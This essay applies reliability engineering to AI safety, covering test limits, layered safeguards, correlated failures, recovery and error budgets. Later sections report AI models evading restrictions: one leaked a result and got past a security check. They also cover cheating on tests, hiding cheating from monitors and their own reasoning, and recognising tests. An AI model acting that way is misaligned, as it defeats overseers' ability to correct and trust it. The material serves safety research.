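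Tests and proofs can reinforce each other, but tests add little when a fault would very rarely cause a failure. Suppose a proof leaves a 10% chance that a fault exists, and the fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 uses on average. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 0.55%. If the fault would cause a failure only once in a billion uses, the same 3,000 uses leave the chance almost unchanged at 10%.

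To estimate the probability that a system is perfect, engineers need to know how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting those figures. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) takes up the wider problem and asks what regulators and insurers should do when expensive analyses that claim accidents are sufficiently improbable still often prove wrong.

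Aviation's record suggests that engineers can sometimes achieve a reliability they cannot demonstrate in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby found no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to build a system to its requirements. They note that manufacturers check their software mainly with code reviews, automated code analysis and tests, and use very little formal verification. However, those engineers understand how their programs work, and they have decades of flight experience to confirm that their methods are adequate.

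### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good case for studying these limits because developers test them over many miles and their safety can be compared with that of human drivers. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and in the mid-2010s about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven.

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Their answer, in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 275 million miles. This comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that the cars are somewhat better than people takes far more driving. If their true death rate is 20% lower, we would expect about 52 deaths in six billion miles, compared with about 65 for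 human drivers, and that difference is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

*Driving to Safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, concluded that developers could not demonstrate the safety of autonomous cars by test-driving alone before selling them. At the time, according to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could not have ruled out a death rate 200 times that of human drivers.

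Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police-recorded crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also allows for the roughly one third that people never report to the police.

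| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo has therefore shown that its cars are safer than the average driver, but not how they compare with a careful one.

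An independent study found broadly similar results. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. In Austin its crash rate was 4% higher, but its cars had driven few miles there. The IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the others do not publish their driverless mileage.

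Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even if Waymo's cars had caused none, confidence that their rate is lower would fall just short of 95%. With one death, the evidence would be weak. Waymo says that it does not yet have enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious-injury crashes. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads.

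So RAND was right that nobody could collect this evidence before release. Waymo collected it by carrying passengers, which was tolerable because a single crash harms few people and leaves time to correct the software. Aircraft safety is much harder to judge from operating experience. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's whole record is about 14 million hours, less than half a percent of the hours needed to show that a system meets the aviation target.

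### Reliability and robustness

The rule of three measures reliability, meaning how seldom a system fails when its inputs arise in the same way as they did in the tests. Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions differ, and a clean test record may provide very little evidence of it. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow. For driving in a snowstorm, n is zero, so 3/n gives no limit. Waymo's cars might cope well with snow, but the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as simulation, a test track or an understanding of how the sensors work.

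Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release has too few on its own. Human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes in ten million miles, so a release's covering that distance without one would be weak evidence of its safety. The company instead approves each release through a safety case, then uses the crash record to check whether its approval process works. This is reasonable if each release resembles the last, but it would be a poor basis for trusting a completely new design.

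### Why the arithmetic fails for advanced AI

Tests of a general-purpose AI model break the assumptions behind the rule of three. For AI developers, this is usually a bigger problem than running enough tests, since they can run millions cheaply.

The trials are often not independent. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts without seeing a harmful answer. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.03%. But if the prompts are all variations on 50 scenarios, and the model responds to every variation in the same way, the developer has effectively run only 50 trials, and the bound is 6%.

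Developers also replace their models often. When a programmer changes ten lines of an ordinary program, engineers can usually work out which parts the change might affect and keep the old test results for the rest. Retraining a network can alter its behaviour anywhere, and nobody understands these networks well enough to say which results still hold, so strictly n goes back to zero.

People then use the model in ways that the developer never tested. A flight computer has a known job in a known aircraft, while a general-purpose model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a children's toy. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do a proper hazard analysis without knowing where it will work. In their view, random tests and "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, give very low confidence. They want theories that would justify drawing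 useful conclusions about the model in use from what has been measured. Such a theory might explain why a model that refuses to help with one type of poison will also refuse to help with others. Without one, the developer cannot tell from test results how the model will behave in untested uses, as with the snowstorm.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike a driverless car, might behave better because it is being tested. Before 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software, written by its engineers, that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The tests were accurate but useless as a guide to pollution on the road. An AI model could do something similar without anyone programming it to, because it may learn to tell tests from real use. Tests tend to have tidier files, invented company names or suspiciously convenient chances to misbehave.

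By late 2026, developers were reporting that some new models showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier ones had. A model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it, but its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence. To estimate how much weaker, suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Out of n clean tests, only (1 − r)n provide evidence about its behaviour when it thinks the situation is real. If r is 99%, then 10,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 100, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. If the model recognises every test, the developer cannot learn about its behaviour in real use from any number of clean tests.

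Nobody knows r. Developers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but this count is at best a lower limit, because a model could recognise a test without writing this down. If a new model misbehaves in tests half as often as the old one and mentions tests twice as often, its developer cannot tell from those two numbers how much of the improvement will last once people start using it.

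More realistic tests should help, especially ones that developers build from records of real use. Their advantage may shrink as models get better at detecting small differences between tests and real use. This is one reason the Alignment Research Center works on estimates that do not rely on tests.

When a model may recognise tests, bad results are more informative than good ones. If a model sabotages its user's work in a test, developers learn that it can do so and have an example to study. But good behaviour in every test could come from a safe model or from one that recognises tests, and developers cannot use the rule of three to determine which they have. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that when developers can get only weak assurance about the model itself, they should turn to designs like run-time assurance.

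## How do layered protections tolerate errors?

A system can stay safe even if no single part is reliable enough, as long as the parts don't all fail together. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, such as a backup pump. Diversity means building those components differently, so that one flaw is less likely to disable them all. Defence in depth means placing several protections in series, so that harm occurs only if they all fail. A nuclear plant, for example, has both emergency cooling and a containment building.

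The two circuit breakers that failed at Salem were redundant but not diverse. The manual switch, with its different coil, added the diversity.

The psychologist James Reason pictured protections as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies this picture to AI and compares it to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect but together prevent many infections. How much another protection helps depends on how often it fails in the same conditions as the others.

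### When failures share a cause

Suppose three layers each miss one harmful case in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. That cause alone lets through 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the harmful cases, or one in 2,000. The other failures are still independent and add less than one in a million. The total is about 500 times what an engineer would calculate by assuming that all failures are independent. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here 5%, the beta factor.

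| Protection | Harmful cases that get through if failures are independent | If 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, each missing 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Three layers, each missing 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Four layers, each missing 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Three layers, each missing 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 20,000 |

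When the layers share a cause of failure, the third layer adds little protection and the fourth adds almost none. Cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would help far more, letting only about one case in 10,000 get past three layers.

Layers can also fail together because some cases are harder than others, even without a shared failure such as a power cut. Suppose 1% of cases are so subtle that each of three layers misses half of them, while each layer misses only 0.5% of the rest. Each layer still misses about 1% overall, but about one case in 800 gets past all three, even though no layer influences another.

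Extra layers can also increase false alarms, because any one of them can block a harmless request. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they will block almost 3%. Overlap is an advantage for false alarms, since layers that block the same harmless requests inconvenience fewer people.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Spare copies of a machine part protect well against wear because they usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same reasoning does not automatically apply to software, where failures come from design mistakes. Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes. N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs, is meant to avoid this problem, but its calculated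 reliability holds only if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

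Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. The shared faults affected programs from both universities, even though the teams were 3,000 miles apart. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures.

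Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticised the experiment repeatedly. They called it a small classroom exercise with casual methods and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also said shared faults had been rare in their own experiments.

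In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also objected that their critics had counted identical faults, when the important question was whether programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs can fail together because of faults that look unrelated and are in different parts of the code. One of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on a NASA study of 20 versions from four universities that also found that failures were not independent.

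I think the reply succeeds, partly because Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence was false for their problem, and accepted that other programs might behave differently. An aircraft manufacturer differs from students writing a few hundred lines of code, but it would still need evidence before assuming that its own programs fail independently.

Voting still helped, with groups of three programs failing on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly one seventeenth of the average rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, nearly 40 times lower.

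Some systems can use diversity without voting. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could land safely without the system, so it only had to detect that something was wrong and didn't need to determine which program was right.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used the original specification and varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

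The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program, so the benefit of voting depended heavily on which programs were in the group. AI agents have made extra versions easy to produce, but a developer still has to find out which ones share faults.

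### AI systems that check AI systems

Developers often use one AI system to check what another is about to do. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much a second check adds. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block, such as an AI agent deleting a company's database. Some checkers were AI models acting as judges, and another was a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in a command's text.

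| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed rules missed more harmful actions than either judge, but they made a better second check because they missed different ones. Using judges from different companies brought no clear advantage. Yang also found that a safeguard can improve without making the whole system safer. Additional rules cut by a fifth the share of harmful actions that the rule list missed, but they did not make a system with three AI judges any safer, because the judges were already catching nearly all of those actions and the rest were not getting through either.

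These results depend on the setting. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions on a set of cloud-computing tasks that they did not cover. The overlap with the judge was only seven cases out of 560, which is too few for a reliable estimate, and Yang does not claim to have established independence.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar danger in software security. If the same kind of model writes a program, reviews it and tests it, a flaw that such models tend to overlook can survive all three stages. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models grow more capable. If this continues, better models will make each layer stronger but the layers less independent, so stacking them will help less than the improvement in each layer suggests.

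### What alignment techniques have in common

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether the main techniques for aligning AI would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions, then used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether each condition could defeat each technique. They ran no experiments. The conditions were:

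- Developers are unwilling to accept the extra cost or weaker performance that comes with the technique.
- AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- A system learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
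- A system applies what it learned in safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A stronger system learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgements | 6 |
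| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, perhaps 6 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, perhaps 3 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides tasks among AI helpers, and a new system learns from the combined work | 2, perhaps 4 |

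Iterated amplification has a range because the paper is inconsistent about it. According to the paper's table, deception and collusion are not problems for the technique, but according to its text, AI systems working on separate parts of a task might deceive and collude.

The three techniques that are cheapest to adopt, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share almost all their weaknesses because they fit into the same training process. Combining them may therefore add much less safety than one would expect from three techniques. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these weaknesses but would be expensive, and companies in a race may not want to pay for them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since each covers most of the other's weaknesses. The main weakness these two share is dangerous generalisation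 from safety training, which could defeat every technique except Scientist AI.

They call the analysis exploratory, and its counts are not probabilities. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception, but one might fail nearly every time and the other only occasionally. The conditions that defeat different techniques can also occur together. They judge that extreme capability could defeat debate and that early deception could defeat representation engineering. A system that was both extremely capable and deceptive might therefore defeat both techniques, although neither condition would do so alone.

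Even so, their advice on research follows from how shared causes affect the chance that layers fail together. A new technique that fails fairly often may be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different situations from the existing layers, as the fixed rules did in Yang's test.

### The record against attackers

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first *International AI Safety Report*, describes four layers of protection for an AI model. Developers train the model to avoid harmful behaviour, run filters and monitors while people use it, and trace the model and its output after release. The fourth layer is society's ability to resist harm and recover from it.

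The supplement reports that models had become somewhat harder to attack, but skilled attackers with ten tries could still get past safeguards about half the time. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers and other participants. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate over ten tries would mean about 7% per try, and an attacker with fifty tries would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer tries.

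The 2026 edition reached much the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues found that developers were increasingly combining safety-trained models with filters on inputs and outputs, and that attacks succeeded less often than before but still at a high rate. They expect layers to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and less with broad social effects such as job losses.

Both editions rely on figures that developers reported for models released up to the summer of 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the latest models. The figures also measure attacks on particular models, but an attacker who gets a harmful answer may still have to evade later monitoring, and then has to put the answer to use.

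### One adversary against every layer

Dung and Mai argue that very high safety will usually require layers of protection, because every technique depends on fallible people and equipment. In their example, ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once one time in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

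Probably no single technique is good enough, but that doesn't mean a stack of them is. Suppose three layers each miss one case in 100. If a shared cause is to let no more than one case in a million past all three, it can account for at most one in 10,000 of each layer's failures. Nobody has shown that shared failures are anywhere near that rare for AI safeguards. In Yang's test, about half of the harmful actions that one AI judge missed also got past the other.

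An adversary can weaken layered protection by choosing the cases. If three independent layers each miss one request in 100, someone sending random requests needs about a million tries on average to get past all three. But an attacker who can tell which layer blocked each request, and can keep what worked against one layer while working on the next, might need only about 100 tries per layer. That is 300 in total, because the tries are added instead of multiplied. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed against each layer in turn got through several of them. Yang likewise warns that even if layers fail almost independently on a fixed set of cases, this gives no protection against someone looking for what every layer misses.

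A misaligned AI system could be this kind of adversary inside the developer's organisation. It might know how the monitors work, and some of them might be copies of the same model. If it also helped to write and test the safeguards, its influence would be a common cause affecting all of them, and adding another AI monitor might not help much.

The two conclusions are compatible. Layers are probably necessary, and they clearly work against accidents and casual misuse. But when an opponent can study all of them, the number of layers matters less than whether at least one would hold after the opponent had beaten the rest. That layer could even be proven to work, like the switch that stops an AI system from flooding the water tank.

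Clifford Beck preferred reactor defences that differ in kind and purpose, and that preference makes sense for AI too. Bengio and colleagues give the example of controls on the materials for a biological weapon. Someone who tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions still has to obtain the materials, and skill at tricking the model is little help against a supplier who checks what customers are buying and why. A very capable AI system might deceive the supplier as well, but it would have to succeed at a different task, against people who had no part in building the other layers.

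## What must hold for a mistake to be corrected?

When every layer of protection fails, safety depends on recovery, which means detecting the failure, stopping its spread and restoring a safe state. Iterative risk reduction relies on recovery, because engineers can learn from an error only if enough survives it for them to try again.

Suppose a bank clerk sends $50,000 to the wrong account. The bank can correct the mistake if four conditions hold:

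- Someone notices it.
- The bank responds before the recipient moves the money elsewhere.
- The payment is reversible.
- Someone has the means and the authority to reverse it.

If any of these conditions is missing, the bank loses the money. A clerk who spots the error within a minute can do nothing if only the manager may cancel payments and the manager is on holiday. Staff at the Salem nuclear plant could have replaced the worn circuit breakers after the first failed shutdown, but nobody had noticed the failure.

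Speed matters most when the damage grows by itself. If a computer worm doubles the number of infected machines every ten minutes, one infected machine becomes 64 after an hour, 4,096 after two hours and nearly 17 million after four. A security team that cuts its response time from four hours to two therefore reduces the damage by a factor of about 4,000. Response time includes noticing the worm and deciding what to do, so a good repair tool helps little if the decision to use it has to wait for a weekly meeting.

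### Failing less often or repairing faster

Engineers often measure a service by its uptime, the share of the time that it works:

uptime = time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair)

A system that runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes an average of 10 hours to repair works for 1,000 of every 1,010 hours, or 99.0% of the time. Making failures ten times rarer raises this to 99.9%, and so does making repairs ten times faster, because only the ratio between the two times matters.

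| Time to failure | Time to repair | Uptime | Failures in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.0% | About 87 |
| 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.9% | About 9 |
| 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 99.9% | About 88 |
| 100 hours | 6 minutes | 99.9% | About 875 |

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley started a research programme called recovery-oriented computing, which focused on repair time. Brown and Patterson argued in *Embracing Failure* (2001) that hardware, software and people will always fail in ways that designers do not foresee. Even rare faults become routine in a large system. Google's search engine then ran on about 8,000 machines, and memory faults stopped about 1% of them each year, or more than one a week.

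One advantage of working on repair time is that engineers can measure it. Fox pointed out in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002) that disk manufacturers quoted 120 years between failures, which hardly any customer could check. By the rule of three, confirming that figure would take 360 disk-years without a failure. But anyone can unplug a disk and time the repair.

Users may also prefer short failures to long ones. In April 2002 most of the auction site eBay was down for 280 minutes. Fox calculated that one six-minute outage a week would have given about the same uptime, with fewer users affected each time and probably no headlines.

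Fast repair also makes imperfect detectors useful. Fox's summary of the programme, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, recommends making operations such as restarts so quick that false alarms do little harm. If a detector gives 50 false alarms for every real failure, and each alarm triggers a restart, the unnecessary restarts take about eight minutes in total when each lasts ten seconds. When each lasts an hour, they take two days, and the operators will probably turn the detector off.

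Repairs can fail too. Brown and Patterson noted that recovery software rarely runs, so its bugs often go unnoticed, and that people under stress make mistakes in at least a tenth of what they do. They wanted operators to practice repairs by deliberately causing faults in the live system, and designers to assume that something else would break during a repair. Fox's group was also adding an undo function to an email server so that operators could try a solution without risking permanent damage. Wildavsky's trial and error also requires that mistakes do little harm, so that people can safely learn from them.

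### Error budgets

Software companies use error budgets, the amount of failure a reliability target allows, to decide how much failure to accept. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, a template from Google, Thurgood (2018) describes a game service that must answer 99.9% of requests correctly. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them. Once it has failed more than that, the team stops releasing changes, apart from urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. Thurgood attributes about 70% of outages to changes, so stopping them should reduce outages. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and give top priority to at least one action that addresses the root cause.

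The error budget settles a recurring argument between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who keep the service running. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers become more careful on their own when the budget is nearly gone, because they don't want to lose their next launch. It adds that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

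An error budget counts all errors equally, but Google warns that some are more serious than others. A contacts app might fail to show some profile pictures, or it might show one user's private contacts to another. Even if the number of errors were the same, Google would keep the app running in the first case and consider shutting it down completely in the second.

Fast repairs can't make up for frequent failures when a failure can be fatal. In the table, the system that fails every 100 hours and takes six minutes to repair has the same uptime as the one that fails every 10,000 hours. But if one failure in 1,000 kills someone, we should expect about 0.9 deaths in ten years from the first system and 0.009 from the second. If a failure would destroy the system for good, its repair time is infinite, and long-run uptime is zero however rare the failure is. When a failure allows no second attempt,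 engineers can only make it rarer.

An AI company could sensibly keep an error budget for slow or unhelpful answers. An error budget for attempts to disable the company's monitoring would be harder to justify, because a single successful attempt might stop the company from detecting and counting later ones.

### Evident and hidden failures

A failure is evident if it shows up in normal operation and hidden if it does not. The former refinery engineer who wrote about AI for MIRI gives the example of a driver who soon notices a flat tyre but may not find out that the spare is flat until it is needed. Hidden failures often affect emergency equipment, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. If the valve that should cut off fuel to a faulty furnace is stuck open, a fault that would have led to an expensive shutdown can cause a deadly fire.

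The standard remedy for hidden failures is to look for them, which the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) calls a failure-finding task. Suppose a valve sticks about once in ten years. If someone tests it every year, it will be stuck for six months on average before anyone finds out, so it will be out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

Unlike a valve, an AI model changes in response to testing if its developers train it on the results. Suppose developers build a test that catches a model deceiving them, then train the model until it passes. The training rewards honesty, but also deception that the test can't detect. The MIRI essay warns that this can turn obvious failures into hidden ones.

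In *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg works out when this should happen. In his mathematical model, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task, whether it does the work or cheats. Developers then add a penalty that takes away the reward whenever a monitor catches the agent cheating. The agent can cheat openly, or it can accept a small deduction to cheat in a way that the monitor catches less often.

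Suppose cheating costs 0.05, hiding it costs another 0.05, and the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of hidden cheating. On a task with no honest solution, the agent can expect these payoffs:

| Action | Before the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheat secretly | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, the agent cheats openly because that earns the most reward. The penalty makes secret cheating the most rewarding option, so training gradually shifts the agent towards it. The monitor used to flag 90% of the cheating and now flags 30%, so the developers see their alarms fall by two thirds even though the agent cheats on these tasks as often as before. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of secret cheating to make it less rewarding than giving up.

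The penalty deters secret cheating on tasks that the agent expects to solve. If the effort of honest work reduces the payoff by 0.2, honest work yields 0.8 on a solvable task, compared with 0.60 for secret cheating. Secret cheating becomes the better choice once the agent thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the task is impossible.

Experiments partly support the model. Hochberg cites one in which researchers penalised an AI whenever a second AI, reading its written reasoning, caught it cheating. After a little of this training the AI behaved better, but after a lot of it the AI still cheated and no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning. In another experiment, AIs trained against a less accurate lie detector deceived in more than 85% of their answers, while training against a more accurate detector made them honest.

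Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs in which other researchers had penalised coding models using detectors that read the models' internal activity. In 119 of the runs, the detector gave the final model a low score for deception. But in 75 of those 119, the model's programs passed the test it could see noticeably more often than they passed the full set of tests, which suggests that many were written to satisfy the visible test. Very large gaps between the two pass rates were less common under stronger penalties, occurring in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and 13 of 90 with the strongest one. So training against a detector can reduce bad behaviour, but developers cannot use the same detector to find out whether it did.

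Developers can use a second monitor that plays no part in training. If it catches 80% of the hidden cheating in the example, it will flag far more cases than the first monitor, and the difference will reveal the problem. This fails if the agent's tricks also work on the second monitor, as they sometimes have in experiments. Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating by repairing the flawed task. He also suggests rewarding the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, this reward would have to exceed 0.60, and developers would have to check some of the reports so that the agent doesn't earn it on tasks it could have solved.

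According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors. Developers can easily break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for unintentionally training models against their own written reasoning, or "chain of thought". Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on that reasoning in its case for safety.

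### Bumpers

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a way to recover from misaligned models in 2025. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It is meant for AI systems about as capable as human experts, and works like this:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful and honest with existing methods.
2. They examine it for misalignment in many different ways, such as studying its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
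3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause.
4. They return to a point in training before the problem arose, change the training and try again.
5. When a model passes, they release it gradually and keep watching. A serious warning sign sends them back to step 3.

Bowman argues that developers need only notice when an attempt at alignment has failed, and that about half a dozen good and largely independent tests should be enough for this, even if no single test is reliable. He does not expect developers to understand alignment well enough to predict which attempt will succeed, and he accepts that this approach largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety.

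How much to trust a model that passes depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose every aligned model passes, and so do 1% of misaligned ones. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 does, about half of the models that pass will be misaligned, because about one of the 99 misaligned models will pass along with the aligned one. A developer who needs dozens of attempts should therefore trust the result much less than one who needs two.

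The odds of success get worse if corrections remove the signs the tests look for but leave the misalignment. Bowman admits that each round of correction puts some selection pressure on the tests. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent tests could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, while an unlucky developer with two or three tests might fail after a handful of rounds. The pressure should be weaker than in Hochberg's example, because developers use a warning sign to decide when to investigate and don't reward the model for avoiding it.

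Bowman also wants researchers who know all the tests to try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them. If they succeed, the tests are inadequate. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, since a model could be misaligned in many other ways. He expects the strategy to become unreliable for systems much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, which might evade the tests in ways that no human researcher would have tried. He hopes that by then trustworthy AI researchers will be helping to find something better.

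### OpenAI's long-running model

A year later, OpenAI went through something like Bowman's cycle. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to the model and monitored its actions.

When this model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped. In one case it published a result that its user had told it to report only inside the company. In another it got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour, partly because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods.

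OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of its unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

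OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should also release models gradually, watch them closely and be ready to withdraw them. Most of the conditions for recovery held in this case. Staff noticed the failures while few people had access, and OpenAI was able and willing to stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and reporting the failures candidly, but thought it had left the cause in place. He thought the model had put finishing the task ahead of what its user wanted, and doubted that it had simply forgotten its instructions. In his view, the new safeguards mostly caught its attempts without making it less inclined to try. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, but not as a lasting solution for models that keep getting better at escaping. He argues that iteration is meant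 to find and fix the underlying problem, and that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it only patches each new symptom.

The difference matters because models are becoming more capable and people are using them more. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts to get around a restriction. If there are 100 attempts a month, one succeeds. If use grows a hundredfold and the model is still as inclined to try, 100 succeed each month, even if the model gets no better at avoiding the monitor. To show that it had fixed the cause, OpenAI would need to report how often the model tries to evade restrictions, preferably in situations unlike those it used to build the new tests. For the replays, it reports only how many attempts the safeguards caught. It also says that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures.

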